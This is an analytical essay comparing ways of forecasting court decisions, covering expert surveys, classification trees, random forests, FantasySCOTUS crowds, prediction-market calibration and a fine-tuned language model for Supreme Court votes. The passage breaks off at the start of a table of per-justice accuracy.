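In a survey, most of the experts who answered said that three of the model's six facts, the circuit, the petitioner and the respondent, had been unimportant to their forecasts. The experts relied heavily on the Court's earlier opinions, which the model ignored. Both the experts and the model took account of the justices' politics. About two-thirds of the experts' answers rated the justices' policy preferences as important, and the direction of the lower court's ruling appeared in nearly all the model's trees.

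### The replies

Suzanna Sherry, a law professor at Vanderbilt, was one of the 83 experts. She forecast three cases and got all of them wrong, as did every other expert assigned to them. The model got all three right. She still had several objections to the contest.

Nobody could explain why the circuit mattered. O'Connor's tree favored conservative rulings from four circuits. Justice Antonin Scalia's tree favored conservative rulings from a different set of five, and liberal rulings on some subjects from a third set of six. Sherry saw nothing that these groups of courts had in common and suspected coincidence. An unexplained pattern can still be useful for forecasting, and the tree did predict O'Connor's votes better than the experts did in a term it had not been built on. But it is hard to tell when a pattern will stop holding without knowing why it exists.

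Sherry also doubted that anyone can code cases consistently. Harold Spaeth, a political scientist whose coding system the researchers used, later recoded about 34 cases they had coded and disagreed with them on 16. She thought it close to nonsense to label every ruling liberal or conservative. She cited *Nguyen v. United States*, in which the Court reversed a criminal conviction because one of the appeals judges had no right to sit on the panel. Careless coding would normally make a model less accurate, so it does not explain why the model won. It does weaken the comparison by subject, since Sherry would have moved four of the sixteen economic cases to other categories.

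Sherry also argued that the term was unusual. For the first time in this Court's nine years, the liberal justices won more of the close cases than the conservatives did. Her point was only that either the model or the experts might win by luck in an unusual term with 68 cases. Such a term would presumably hurt a model built on earlier terms at least as much as it hurt experts, who could adjust to the news. She challenged the researchers to repeat the contest in a more representative term, with experts who cared less about the outcomes.

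That last condition concerns her most interesting explanation, wishful thinking. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, the Court considered whether Congress could extend existing copyrights. Many copyright scholars thought the extension was badly flawed, and all three experts predicted that the Court would strike it down. The Court upheld it 7–2, which people without a stake in copyright law might have expected. Lawyers show a similar bias when they overrate their own side, but these experts had no client and were attached to their own view of the law.

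The political scientist Gregory Caldeira (2004) called the project a great idea and urged the team to continue it. According to Epstein's *Introduction to the Symposium*, Caldeira would have been astonished if the model had lost, because formulas had so often beaten human judgment in other fields. He guessed that less expert people would have made fewer errors because they would have had fewer convictions to protect, but the 2002 contest did not test this.

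In her reply, Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, compared these results with the predictions in her own reports on the term. She had made predictions in 16 cases and got 12 right, also 75%, with two wrong and two partly right. Greenhouse relied heavily on the oral arguments she attended, whereas the model and the experts had to make their predictions before argument. She also chose which cases to predict and could skip the doubtful ones. Her score therefore does not show that a good reporter is as accurate as the model, but it suggests that oral argument contains useful information that the model and the experts lacked.

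In the fourth reply, Susan Silbey wrote that forecasting might make lawmaking more democratic, but worried that it might also help to trap people in an ever more calculating system.

### Two centuries of decisions

The 2002 model could work only while the same nine justices sat together. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) built a model that still works when justices join or leave the Court, and tested it on about 28,000 cases and more than 240,000 votes from 1816 to 2015.

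They used a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many classification trees. Each tree is built from a random sample of the past data and a random selection of the facts, so the trees make different mistakes. A chance pattern that misleads one tree, such as a link to a particular circuit, therefore tends to have little effect on the average.

The data came from the Supreme Court Database, a public record of the Court's decisions that Spaeth began. The model used the kinds of facts the 2002 team had used and many more, including the month of argument and whether lower courts disagreed on the question. The researchers also calculated measures of past behavior, such as how often each justice had voted to reverse or had dissented, and how far the justice's usual politics were from the ruling under review.

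To forecast a term, they trained the forest only on earlier terms, which avoids leakage between cases of the same term. For example, a forecast for a case decided in January made no use of rulings from the previous autumn. They added five trees at the start of each new term and usually started a new forest when a justice left or joined the Court.

For comparison they used a very simple rule: predict whatever outcome was most common over the past ten terms.

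| | Cases | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| Most common outcome of the past ten terms | 67.5% | 66.2% |

The forest's lead was less than 3 points on cases and nearly 6 points on votes. The comparison slightly favored the simple rule, because the researchers chose ten terms as the length that worked about best over the whole period, which nobody could have known in advance. The forest identified 83% of the cases that did not end in reversal but only half of those that did, which were less common.

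For most of this history, the Court affirmed more often than it reversed, so the always-reverse rule would have done badly. But in the 35 terms up to 2015, the Court reversed in 63% of its cases. The experts of 2002 predicted 59% of cases correctly, which is below that long-run reversal rate. The 2002 model did well above it, but Martin and colleagues do not say how many of their 68 cases were reversals, so readers cannot tell from their article how much of the model's success came from the base rate.

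The forest did worst after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005, the period that matters most to anyone who wants to use it now. Its results during that period dipped relative to both the ten-term rule and the always-reverse rule. Katz and colleagues could not tell whether the Court had changed in a lasting way, but thought it had become less predictable.

Two of the inputs may also have inflated the model's accuracy. One is the time between argument and decision, which helps because the quickest rulings are usually unanimous. Katz and colleagues point out that a forecaster could update this figure weekly while waiting, but that makes their accuracy that of a forecast made on the eve of the ruling. The other is the issue code. Sherry had noted that cases are easier to classify after the Court has written its opinion, because the opinion emphasizes some issues and plays down others. A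 forecaster who codes a pending case from the briefs does not have the opinion as a guide.

### Listening to the argument

In 2019 three researchers found the same weakness in models that use only general facts about a case. They studied decisions from 2005 to 2015 with boosted trees, a method that builds trees one after another, each concentrating on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. Boosting suits problems in which many facts each help a little. Yet with facts from the Supreme Court Database alone, the model was more than 7 percentage points less accurate than always predicting that the petitioner wins, which was right 68% of the time. None of the other models they tried beat that rule on those facts either.

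The model improved when the researchers used 55 measurements of what the justices had said, taken from transcripts of oral argument. With these it was right in 72.5% of cases. Adding the case facts raised that to 74%, or about five more correct predictions in a term of 80 cases than the petitioner rule would give. Its largest gain over the rule was 16 points, in federalism cases, and it gained 9 points in judicial power cases. The experts had done better than the trees in both areas in 2002, so the justices' remarks may supply some of the legal detail that the earlier model lacked.

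The 74% should be discounted, however, because the researchers split the cases at random into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine, so the predictions could draw on information from other cases of the same term.

A much simpler way to use the transcript is to count each justice's questions to the two lawyers. Justices tend to direct more questions and more words to the side they will vote against, presumably because they want to test the argument that troubles them. A forecaster can therefore predict that each justice will vote against the lawyer who got more of that justice's questions. Adding up the predicted votes gives a forecast for the case, as does comparing the question totals for the whole bench.

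Raw question counts can mislead, because some justices talk far more than others and some always press one side harder. Comparing the split in a given case with that justice's usual split works better. If the justice in the example normally asks petitioners twice as many questions as respondents, twelve to five is close to normal and is little help in predicting the vote.

The legal analyst Adam Feldman compared several such measures on the Court's latest term in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (2026), which covers 56 signed decisions and 495 votes in cases argued between October 2025 and April 2026. He tests counts of words and speaking turns, shares of questioning, measures adjusted for each justice and totals for the whole Court. He compares them with the petitioner rule, which he says has historically been right at least 66% of the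 time, and with Martin–Quinn scores, which two members of the 2002 team devised to place each justice on a left–right scale based on past votes. He also tests models that combine ideology with the questioning, and scores predictions of votes and winners separately.

A case from the same term shows the risk of reading too much into an argument. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the police had obtained location records from Google under a geofence warrant, which covers the phones near a particular place at a particular time. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow such warrants. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining Okello Chatrie's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. One account after the decision called the ruling "somewhat surprising".

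The surprise arose because reporters' impressions were wrong, which does not show that a count of questions would also have been wrong. The reporters were also only partly wrong. According to Legalytics' *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion*, an article in Feldman's newsletter, the Court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, so the police may yet be able to use such warrants. The article scores 57 cases from the term by how closely the opinions followed the issues and reasoning of the argument. *Chatrie* scored 87.8 out of 100, almost exactly the average. The privacy concerns that decided the case came up at argument, but observers misjudged how much they mattered to the justices. Because the scores compare transcripts with finished opinions, they measure how well a ruling can be traced back to the argument, which is easier than forecasting it.

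Counting ignores what the justices actually say. Stiglitz trained a language model on the text itself.

### Consultants and models on individual jurors

Juries have no voting record, but individual jurors can fill in a questionnaire. Before an American trial, the judge and lawyers question prospective jurors, and the lawyers can have some removed. In expensive cases, lawyers may pay jury consultants tens of thousands of dollars for advice on whom to remove. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, tested whether these consultants predict jurors' views better than a simple model does.

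The researchers recruited 410 people online to act as mock jurors in a case about a worker who claimed to have been wrongfully fired. Each person answered questions about their background, work experience and attitudes to issues such as discrimination and corporate responsibility, then read a summary of the case and chose the plaintiff, the defense or neither. Three professional consultants, working separately, read the questionnaires and case materials and classified each juror as leaning toward the plaintiff or the defense. The researchers trained two models on 273 of the jurors and used the other 137 to compare the models with the consultants.

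| Method | Correct, of 137 jurors |
|---|---|
| Majority of the three consultants | 69.3% |
| Nearest neighbors (the verdict of the most similar jurors in the training group) | 79.6% |
| Random forest | 81.8% |

The paper's precision and recall figures imply that 78 of the 137 jurors took the same side, so always predicting that side would have been right 57% of the time. The consultants' accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than that, and the forest's was 25 points higher. The forest was right and the consultants wrong on 21 jurors, while the reverse happened on only four, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

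The most useful answers were about attitudes, such as whether diversity initiatives give some groups an unfair advantage. Leaving out demographic information such as race and gender did not reduce either model's accuracy, which matters because the Constitution forbids lawyers to remove jurors for their race or sex. Answers about diversity may still correlate with race, and Murthy and colleagues did not test whether the models' errors differed between groups.

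The models had more information than the consultants, although the paper describes it as identical. The models had learned from the verdicts of 273 people in this very case, while the consultants had only the questionnaires, the case materials and their own experience. A lawyer preparing for a real trial could get such data only by running a mock trial with hundreds of people. The comparison therefore suggests that a consultant without a mock trial is less accurate than a simple model with one. Consultants who had studied the same 273 verdicts might have done better than 69%. In court they would also hear prospective jurors speak, which the experiment left out.

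The jurors' decisions were also easier to predict than those of real jurors. The study's jurors all judged one case from a written summary, without hearing witnesses or deliberating. Murthy and colleagues removed the jurors who chose neither side, and these are presumably the hardest to predict. The paper does not make clear how many were removed, since the two groups of 273 and 137 already add up to all 410 participants. In a real jury, the undecided members may settle the verdict, and people who lean one way after reading a summary may change their minds after hearing eleven others.

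## The case for crowds and prediction markets

The trial lawyers whom Jacobson and colleagues studied became more accurate after seeing just one partner's estimate. Supporters of crowds want to extend this gain by combining estimates from hundreds or thousands of people. Each person may know something about a case that others have missed, and if people make different mistakes, those mistakes tend to cancel out.

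In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how strong this effect could be. If each member of a group has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of three people will be right 65% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently, and a majority is no more accurate than one person if everyone shares the same false impression. Court watchers read the same briefs and newspapers, so they may make the same mistakes. In 2002 all three copyright experts wrongly expected the Supreme Court to strike down the law in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*.

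In a prediction market, the crowd bets money by trading contracts that pay out if an event happens. People therefore have a reason to bet more when they know more and to stay out when they know little. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered knowledge that no central planner could gather. In 2006 Miriam Cherry and Robert Rogers proposed a market called Tiresias for Supreme Court decisions. Nobody built it, but in 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a free game for predicting the Court's decisions.

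### How the league works

On FantasySCOTUS, players predict whether each justice will vote to affirm or reverse, and they earn ten points for each correct prediction. The site lists most cases within days of the Court agreeing to hear them. Players can change their predictions until the ruling, and the site displays the running totals. Anyone can join. The top prize has ranged from a golden gavel to $10,000. Players don't trade or risk any money, so the league produces vote totals but no market price.

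In the first season of FantasySCOTUS, the 2009 term, about 5,000 members made more than 11,000 predictions on 81 cases, and the top-ranked players got over 75% of cases right (Reason 2011). In *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog*, Blackman (2011) claimed that the crowd could beat a leading expert, the Supreme Court lawyer Tom Goldstein. Blackman reports that the crowd got 11 of the last 14 rulings of the next term right (79%) and Goldstein got nine (64%). But Goldstein made no prediction in two of those cases, which the 64% counts as misses. He was right in 75% of the 12 cases he did predict.

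The crowd was at a disadvantage in this contest because its members had made their predictions months earlier. Goldstein waited until the last weeks of the term, when he could look at which justices had already written opinions and work out who was probably writing each remaining one.

### Which players to count

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, who had built the two-century random forest, ran a larger test. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) analyzed 636,859 predicted votes that 7,284 players had made on 425 cases between the 2011 and 2016 terms.

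This crowd's membership changed from term to term, unlike the fixed group that Condorcet imagined. The typical player took part in one term, and only six people played in all six. Larger prizes in the middle years attracted many newcomers, who predicted a few cases and left. The players made fewer than 3% of the predictions they could have made.

A forecaster using such data has to decide whom to count and how much weight to give each person. Katz and colleagues tried counting only players who had predicted a minimum number of cases, only those above a certain accuracy, only the top-ranked few, or only those whose record was significantly better than the always-reverse rule. They tried equal weights, weights that rose in proportion to a player's record or experience, and weights that fell steeply from the top-ranked player down, testing 277,201 combinations in all. They judged players in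 each case only on earlier rulings, so that later results could not leak into the forecast. Keeping only each player's final prediction of each vote left 545,845 predictions.

| Rule | Cases | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 64.6% | 61.5% |
| Majority of all players | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| Most accurate player so far | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Most accurate player with at least five cases | 72.8% | 72.2% |
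| Best 22 players with at least five cases, weighted by rank | 80.8% | 77.1% |

The majority vote of all players beat the always-reverse rule by only about eight cases in six years. Following the most accurate player did no better, probably because a player could have a perfect record after predicting one case correctly. When only players who had predicted at least five cases were eligible, following the most accurate player, or players when there were ties, beat the majority vote by more than 6 points.

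Pooling predictions still helped, as long as the pool was small and its members had good track records. Replacing the single leader with the best 22 players added another 8 points. Each player in that crowd has about 10% less weight than the one ranked just above, so the leader counts about eight times as much as the 22nd.

The 80.8% is the highest of 277,201 results, and nobody in 2011 could have known which rule would do best. The average over all the rules is a fairer guide. It exceeded the always-reverse rule by 9.5 percentage points on cases, which makes it about 74%, and by 12 points on votes. Only eight rules failed to beat always-reverse on cases, and all eight took a majority of players ranked in the top two, which often produced a tie. A forecaster who had guessed that ten players with ten cases each would make a good crowd would have chosen one of the better rules. The evidence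 that some sensible crowd beats the base rate is therefore strong, though a forecaster choosing a rule in advance probably could not have reached 80%.

None of these figures measure calibration, because players predict only "affirm" or "reverse" and give no probability. We can't infer a probability from the share who predict "reverse". If every player thought a justice was 60% likely to reverse, all of them would predict a reversal, and the crowd would look certain.

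### The recent terms

Blackman announces the crowd's results each summer on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors. The crowd predicted 81% of 59 cases correctly in the 2021 term (*Congratulations to Bill Corteal, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2021*) and 75% of 56 cases in the 2022 term (*Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*). It predicted 83% of cases correctly in the 2023 term and 76% of 55 cases in the 2024 term (*Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024*, 2025).

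Blackman called the 2024 term less predictable than some recent ones, but the range of accuracy across these four terms, from 75% to 83%, could be chance. The average is 79%, and a crowd with that long-run accuracy would typically be 5 points above or below it in a term of 55 cases.

The crowd predicted 76% of case outcomes correctly in the 2024 term, but the Court reversed in 73% of cases by Stiglitz's count, so the crowd got only about two more cases right than a rule of always predicting reversal. Its advantage was much larger on individual justices' votes, where it got about 80% right and the rule got 65%. Like the experts in 2002, the crowd may have misjudged the justices who decide close cases. In the same term, Stiglitz's language model got fewer votes right than the crowd but more cases.

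The 2024 champion, Kirill Muzyka, was a Russian master's student in political science with no law degree. He listened to the oral arguments and paid most attention to questions that helped a lawyer, because, he said, justices press both sides on weak points but seldom help the side they will vote against. Muzyka found Justices Alito, Sotomayor and Jackson easy to read, and Roberts, Thomas and Barrett harder. He had more trouble with technical cases about the wording of statutes than with famous constitutional cases, because he thought the justices often came to the technical ones without firm views.

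Muzyka's score is hard to interpret. Blackman reports 4,840 points out of a possible 4,950, which would mean that Muzyka got 98% of the votes right. But in the announcements for 2021 and 2022, the maximum works out to 100 points a case instead of 90. On that scale Muzyka's score would be 88%, closer to the winning scores of 81% and 83% in those two terms.

In April 2026, Blackman wrote in *Justice Alito*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that interest in the league had faded and that he kept it going mostly as a novelty. He gave three reasons: fewer votes are in doubt on the present Court, coding cases for the companion algorithm took too long, and AI systems now predict cases better than that algorithm did. He also wrote that the best players had correctly predicted up to 85% of cases.

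### From a price to a probability

The two largest prediction markets are Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. A contract on either pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the contract "the government wins" costs 40 cents. A trader who thinks the government has a 50% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% can buy the other side for 60 cents and also expects to gain 10 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until the money on each side balances. People then read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance that the government wins.

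The price can differ from traders' average belief, as the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006. Suppose traders with 40% of the money think the government has a 95% chance of winning, traders with the other 60% think it has a 30% chance, and everyone bets all they have. A "yes" contract will then trade at 40 cents, because 40% of the money is bet on "yes". But the average belief, weighted by money, is 56%.

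Fees and delay also leave some pricing errors uncorrected. If it costs 2 cents to trade a contract, nobody gains by correcting a price that is 1 cent off. Delay matters more for unlikely events. Someone who is sure that a contract at 5 cents will fail has to put up 95 cents to earn 5, and may wait most of a year for the Court to rule. Few people do this, so the price of the long shot stays too high. Gamblers also like a small chance of a large win. The resulting pattern, in which long shots cost too much and favorites too little, is called favorite-longshot bias. Researchers first saw it at racetracks in the 1940s.

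In a market with little trading, one person can move the price, and few others have enough at stake to correct it. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares prices in the 2024 elections with forecasts based on polls. Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based model for the national presidential race, the state presidential races and the Senate races, but not for House districts, where the contracts attracted little money and ran for only six days. Big bettors can be a problem in large markets too. One trader, known as Théo, had $42 million on a Republican win in 2024 and at one point held over a fifth of the "yes" shares on Polymarket, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*.

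Some traders may already know the outcome they are betting on. *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly picked an unlikely candidate as the next White House press secretary. The same problem could easily arise with the Supreme Court, because the justices usually vote in private within days of argument, and they and their clerks may know the result months before the public does. With a jury verdict, there are no insiders until deliberation begins. Illegal bets by insiders would make the price more accurate, so anyone who relies on the price may be relying partly on those bets.

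Contracts also need a rule for every way a case can end. The Court may dismiss a case, decide it on a side issue, or split without a majority, and the contract must still settle as "yes" or "no". The ruling in the geofence case, *Chatrie v. United States*, was only a partial defeat for the police, but a contract on "the police win" would still have had to settle one way or the other.

The forecasting site Good Judgment Open, where people state probabilities without betting money, asked whether the Court would rule against Louisiana's congressional map in its 2024 term. The question would close as "No" if the Court did not decide in time. On the last day, according to SCOTUSblog, the Court put the case off to the next term. The question closed as "No", although the justices had not ruled on the map.

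The final crowd forecast had been 42% "yes", which combined the chance that the Court would rule that term with the chance that Louisiana's opponents would win if it did. If forecasters saw an 80% chance of a ruling that term, they gave the opponents about a 53% chance of winning once the Court ruled. Only 23 people had taken part, compared with an average of 160 on the site's older questions. According to Good Judgment Open, a question about a Texas age-verification law drew 24 people, who on average gave a 7% chance to the outcome that did not happen.

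### The tariff case and the health-care case

The question in *Learning Resources v. Trump* was whether an emergency-powers statute lets the president impose tariffs. Polymarket and Kalshi opened contracts on September 2, 2025, on whether the Court would rule in favor of the tariffs, and traders bet more than $10 million. Until the end of October, the price on Polymarket moved between about 40 and 50 cents, while Kalshi's sometimes dipped into the 30s. Neither side's written brief moved the price much.

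On the morning of the argument, November 5, traders gave the government about a 40% chance of winning. The price began to fall when Solicitor General John Sauer started speaking for the government, and it reached 18% before the opposing lawyer spoke. Prices on both exchanges then settled at around 25%. While the case was pending in early 2026, traders pushed the price back up to the mid-30s, and it later fell again. In February the Court ruled 6–3 that the statute does not authorize tariffs, in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts (summarized in Bomboy, 2026).

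The traders favored the correct outcome. The price had mostly been below 50 cents since September, so oral argument changed their confidence more than their prediction. It is hard to say whether they learned from Sauer's performance or from what the justices had already decided to ask.

One case is not enough to judge whether 25% was the right number. The government's loss was 75% likely if its true chance of winning was 25%, and 60% likely if that chance was 40%, so the loss was only 1.25 times as likely under the lower number. Distinguishing a true chance of 25% from one of 35% takes about 75 unrelated cases in which the market price was 25 cents, more than the Court hears in a term.

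In 2012, traders on the Irish exchange Intrade favored the wrong outcome in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, the Supreme Court case on the requirement that Americans buy health insurance. After an argument in which several justices questioned the government's lawyer harshly, traders came to think the Court would strike the requirement down, and they put the chance at about 75% just before the ruling. The Court upheld it 5–4.

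The traders had read part of the argument correctly. Five justices rejected the government's main claim, that Congress could impose the requirement under its power over commerce. But Roberts, one of the five, joined the four liberal justices to uphold the requirement as a tax. Hostile questions about the leading argument can show what the justices think of it and still mislead people about who will win.

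A price of 75% on an event that did not happen gives a Brier score of 0.56, and the 25% price on the tariffs gives 0.06. The average is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% both times. Two cases are too few to show that markets are worse than a coin flip, and the tariff case alone was not enough to show that they are reliable.

### Calibration across many markets

The best evidence on calibration comes from trades on subjects other than court decisions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 and sorts the Kalshi contracts into six categories. The figures below are averages that give larger trades more weight.

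| Kalshi category | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.117 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | 0.022 | 0.087 | 0.160 |
| Finance | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| Weather | 0.016 | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Sports | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.185 |
| Crypto | 0.007 | 0.073 | 0.174 |

Political prices had by far the worst calibration but the best Brier score, because they were much better than the others at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Political prices were consistently too close to 50%. When a political contract cost 75 cents, the event happened about 89% of the time. At the same price, weather events happened about 69% of the time.

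Le describes the error with a formula that stretches or shrinks the prices:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the price and P is how often the event happens. Prices are calibrated if a is 0 and b is 1. They are too close to 50% if b is greater than 1, and too extreme if it is less than 1. For political contracts between two days and a month from the end, b was 1.83. If a is 0, the event behind a 70-cent contract would then have about an 83% chance of happening.

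Averaged over all categories and trade sizes, b was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract ended and 1.32 more than a month before. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last two days, but b reached 1.74 more than a month out. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million Kalshi sports trades and found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but less so as the end approached.

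A trader in a court contract cannot easily use these corrections, because the Court does not announce in advance which day it will decide a case. None of Le's six categories is for courts, and the ten kinds of political contract that Le examines separately include governors' races and New York mayoral contracts but no rulings. Across those ten kinds and the time left to run, b ranged from −0.14, in a thinly traded group, to over 4. If the tariff contract had behaved like the average political contract more than a month from the end, its price of 25 cents after the argument would have meant about a 13% chance, but this is a guess, because nobody has measured b for court contracts.

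The number of trades also overstates the amount of evidence. Le's 4.9 million political trades on Kalshi cover 6,609 contracts on roughly 850 events, and trades on the same event all depend on its outcome. Accounting for this makes the margins of error about 50 times wider, and Le estimates that about half the variation in b between groups of trades is noise.

Kalshi's own researchers studied 2.3 million bets and reported a Brier score of 0.02 just before a market closes and about 0.09 three months earlier, according to *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026). Scores were best for elections and economic indicators and weaker for sports and for bets on what words President Trump would say. They are hard to interpret without the base rate, because if 10% of a set of contracts pay out, someone who forecasts 10% for every contract also scores 0.09.

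The evidence that more money makes prices more accurate is less clear than the exchanges suggest. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) covered 5,703 resolved Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on subjects such as wars, tariffs and inflation. Among contracts that had lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but there was no significant link among shorter ones. Accuracy improved until early 2025 but did not improve after that.

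Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang, of Vanderbilt University, studied about 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. They found that 93% of markets on PredictIt, a small exchange, predicted the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News, reasonably, that calibration is the proper test, since contracts priced at 60 cents should fail about 40% of the time. Clinton replied that their main finding was that identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, so at least one price had to be wrong, and that the daily changes in those prices were largely unrelated.

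### Betting on a jury

Nobody seems to have published a systematic record of market prices on court cases, including jury trials. The best-documented example is Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's founding purpose as a charity. A jury in Oakland, California, heard it in the spring of 2026.

Capital Brief's *Is Elon Musk winning his court fight over OpenAI?* reported that traders gave Musk a 67.3% chance of winning in January. The price was 58% at the start of the trial, and Kalshi's was 53.5% early on. On one day of Musk's testimony, it fell from 67% before dawn to 48% by the evening, according to the newsletter The 7 Oracles. After he finished testifying, it was 35.9%. News that he had texted an OpenAI co-founder about a deal days before the trial gave traders another reason to doubt him, though the price had edged back up to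 40% by early May. By the Friday before deliberation, it had dropped to nearly 20%, Semafor reported.

The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day and dismissed his claims.

The large price swings reported here, up to 19 points in a day, are not by themselves evidence of overreaction. If a price p is a calibrated probability, the squares of all its future changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). For a price of 58%, that is about 0.24. The squares of the moves reported here, including the final drop to zero, add up to about 0.15, though smaller daily moves would add to that total. Clinton and Huang did find signs of overreaction in the 2024 election, where 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets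 tended to reverse one day's move on the next.

The final price of 20% was on the right side of 50%, but a price of 45% would have been too. The verdict also depended on the filing deadline, and a contract on who wins combines that question with how jurors viewed OpenAI's conduct. The market was small, with about $890,000 traded by early May, according to the newsletter Briefs, less than a tenth of the amount traded on the tariff case. Traders on Kalshi also gave the *New York Times* a 70.5% chance of winning its copyright suit against OpenAI, but that suit, like most civil suits, could settle before a jury hears it.

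## The case for language models that read the case file

A trader can read the briefs, the lower court's opinion and the argument transcript before naming a price, while a classification tree uses only a handful of coded facts. The 2002 trees could not distinguish *Grutter* from *Gratz*, but the briefs showed that the law school weighed each applicant individually, while the undergraduate college gave automatic points for race.

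Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can use the documents in a case file. They process each phrase in context, so the word "jurisdictional" in a brief can affect the forecast differently depending on the parties, the history of the case and the justice whose vote is in question. Supporters argue that such a model, once trained on every vote of the past fifteen years, can weigh a whole case as an experienced court watcher does.

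### From the briefs to a forecast

Stiglitz published the most detailed attempt in April 2026. He collected the lower court's opinion, the briefs and the argument transcript for about a thousand Supreme Court cases, starting with the 2010 term, when Justice Elena Kagan joined the Court. He thought that including older cases would make it harder to learn about the present justices from recent ones.

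The forecasting model reads a structured summary of each case rather than the full file. With only a thousand cases to learn from, a model trained on full files would pick up quirks of particular documents, so Stiglitz first used other language models to extract the points most likely to matter. These include the legal stakes, such as what would follow for courts and agencies if the Court adopted one rule over another. The summaries also cover how often each justice questioned each side, how friendly or hostile the questions were, and who interrupted whom.

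Stiglitz then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, by training it further on examples of this one task. Each example paired a case summary and a justice's name with that justice's vote, and all of them came from the 2010 to 2023 terms. Training took three to four hours on a single graphics processor. The quality of the summaries mattered more than the training settings. Fixing a bug that had garbled some summaries raised accuracy by two to four percentage points.

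For a new case, the model gives the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. Stiglitz turns the nine probabilities into a forecast by simulating the case 10,000 times, drawing a vote for each justice and counting how often a majority reverses. The justices tend to vote together, so the draws can't be independent. If nine justices each have a 60% chance of voting to reverse, a majority reverses 73% of the time when they vote independently, but only 60% of the time when they always vote as a block. Stiglitz therefore adds a shared random influence to all nine draws, a technique banks have applied to loans that default together.

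Stiglitz kept the 2024 term out of training and used it as the test. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before that term began, so the base model could not have learned the rulings in advance. But Stiglitz says only that "frontier LLMs" wrote the summaries, and if those models were trained on data from after the rulings, their summaries could contain hints of the outcomes.

### The 2024 term

Stiglitz also reran the older methods on the same term, with some changes to fit them to the present Court.

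| Method | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| The same model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Random forest of Katz and colleagues | 68% | 75% |
| The 2002 trees, adapted | 68% | 72% |
| Always reverse | 65% | 73% |

The random forest's accuracy falls from 75% to 73% if it uses only facts known by the time of argument. So neither of the older methods was clearly better at forecasting case outcomes than always predicting reversal.

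Stiglitz's model beat the rule of always forecasting reversal by five cases out of 56. It forecast reversal in 47 cases, although the Court reversed in only 41. The model differed from the rule in the nine cases where it forecast that the Court would affirm, and it was right in seven of them. Random guessing would get at least seven of those nine right about 9% of the time, so one term leaves some doubt about the model's lead over the rule. It is harder to tell whether the model also beats human crowds, because the crowd had more time and information.

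The model's Brier score is 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Stiglitz takes the lower score to mean slightly better forecasts, but a good score was also easier to get for cases, because the Court reversed in 73% of cases and the justices cast only 65% of their votes to reverse. The skill score, which measures improvement over the base rate, is about 0.25 for votes and 0.18 for cases. The model therefore improves more on the base rate for votes, although its accuracy is higher for cases.

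Its expected calibration error on votes is 0.058. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.04 by chance on 500 unrelated votes spread evenly over ten bins, and more if the votes were related, so the figure shows little real miscalibration. For cases, Stiglitz used three bins and got 0.09. Chance would produce nearly that much error with 56 cases, so the result is weak evidence about case-level calibration.

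The model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident, and in about three-quarters of the rest. The spread of its probabilities suggests that about 14 cases met that threshold, and a calibrated forecaster would have gotten about two of them wrong. The model may have been lucky, or its probabilities may have been slightly too low.

### Which justices were hard to predict

Stiglitz reports the model's accuracy for each justice and notes that Roberts was among the easier ones to predict. That is partly because Roberts usually votes to reverse. Readers can estimate how accurate the always-reverse rule would have been for each justice from Stiglitz's figures for precision (the share of forecast reversals that were right) and recall (the share of actual reversals that the model forecast).

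| Justice | Always reverse | Model | Gain from oral argument |
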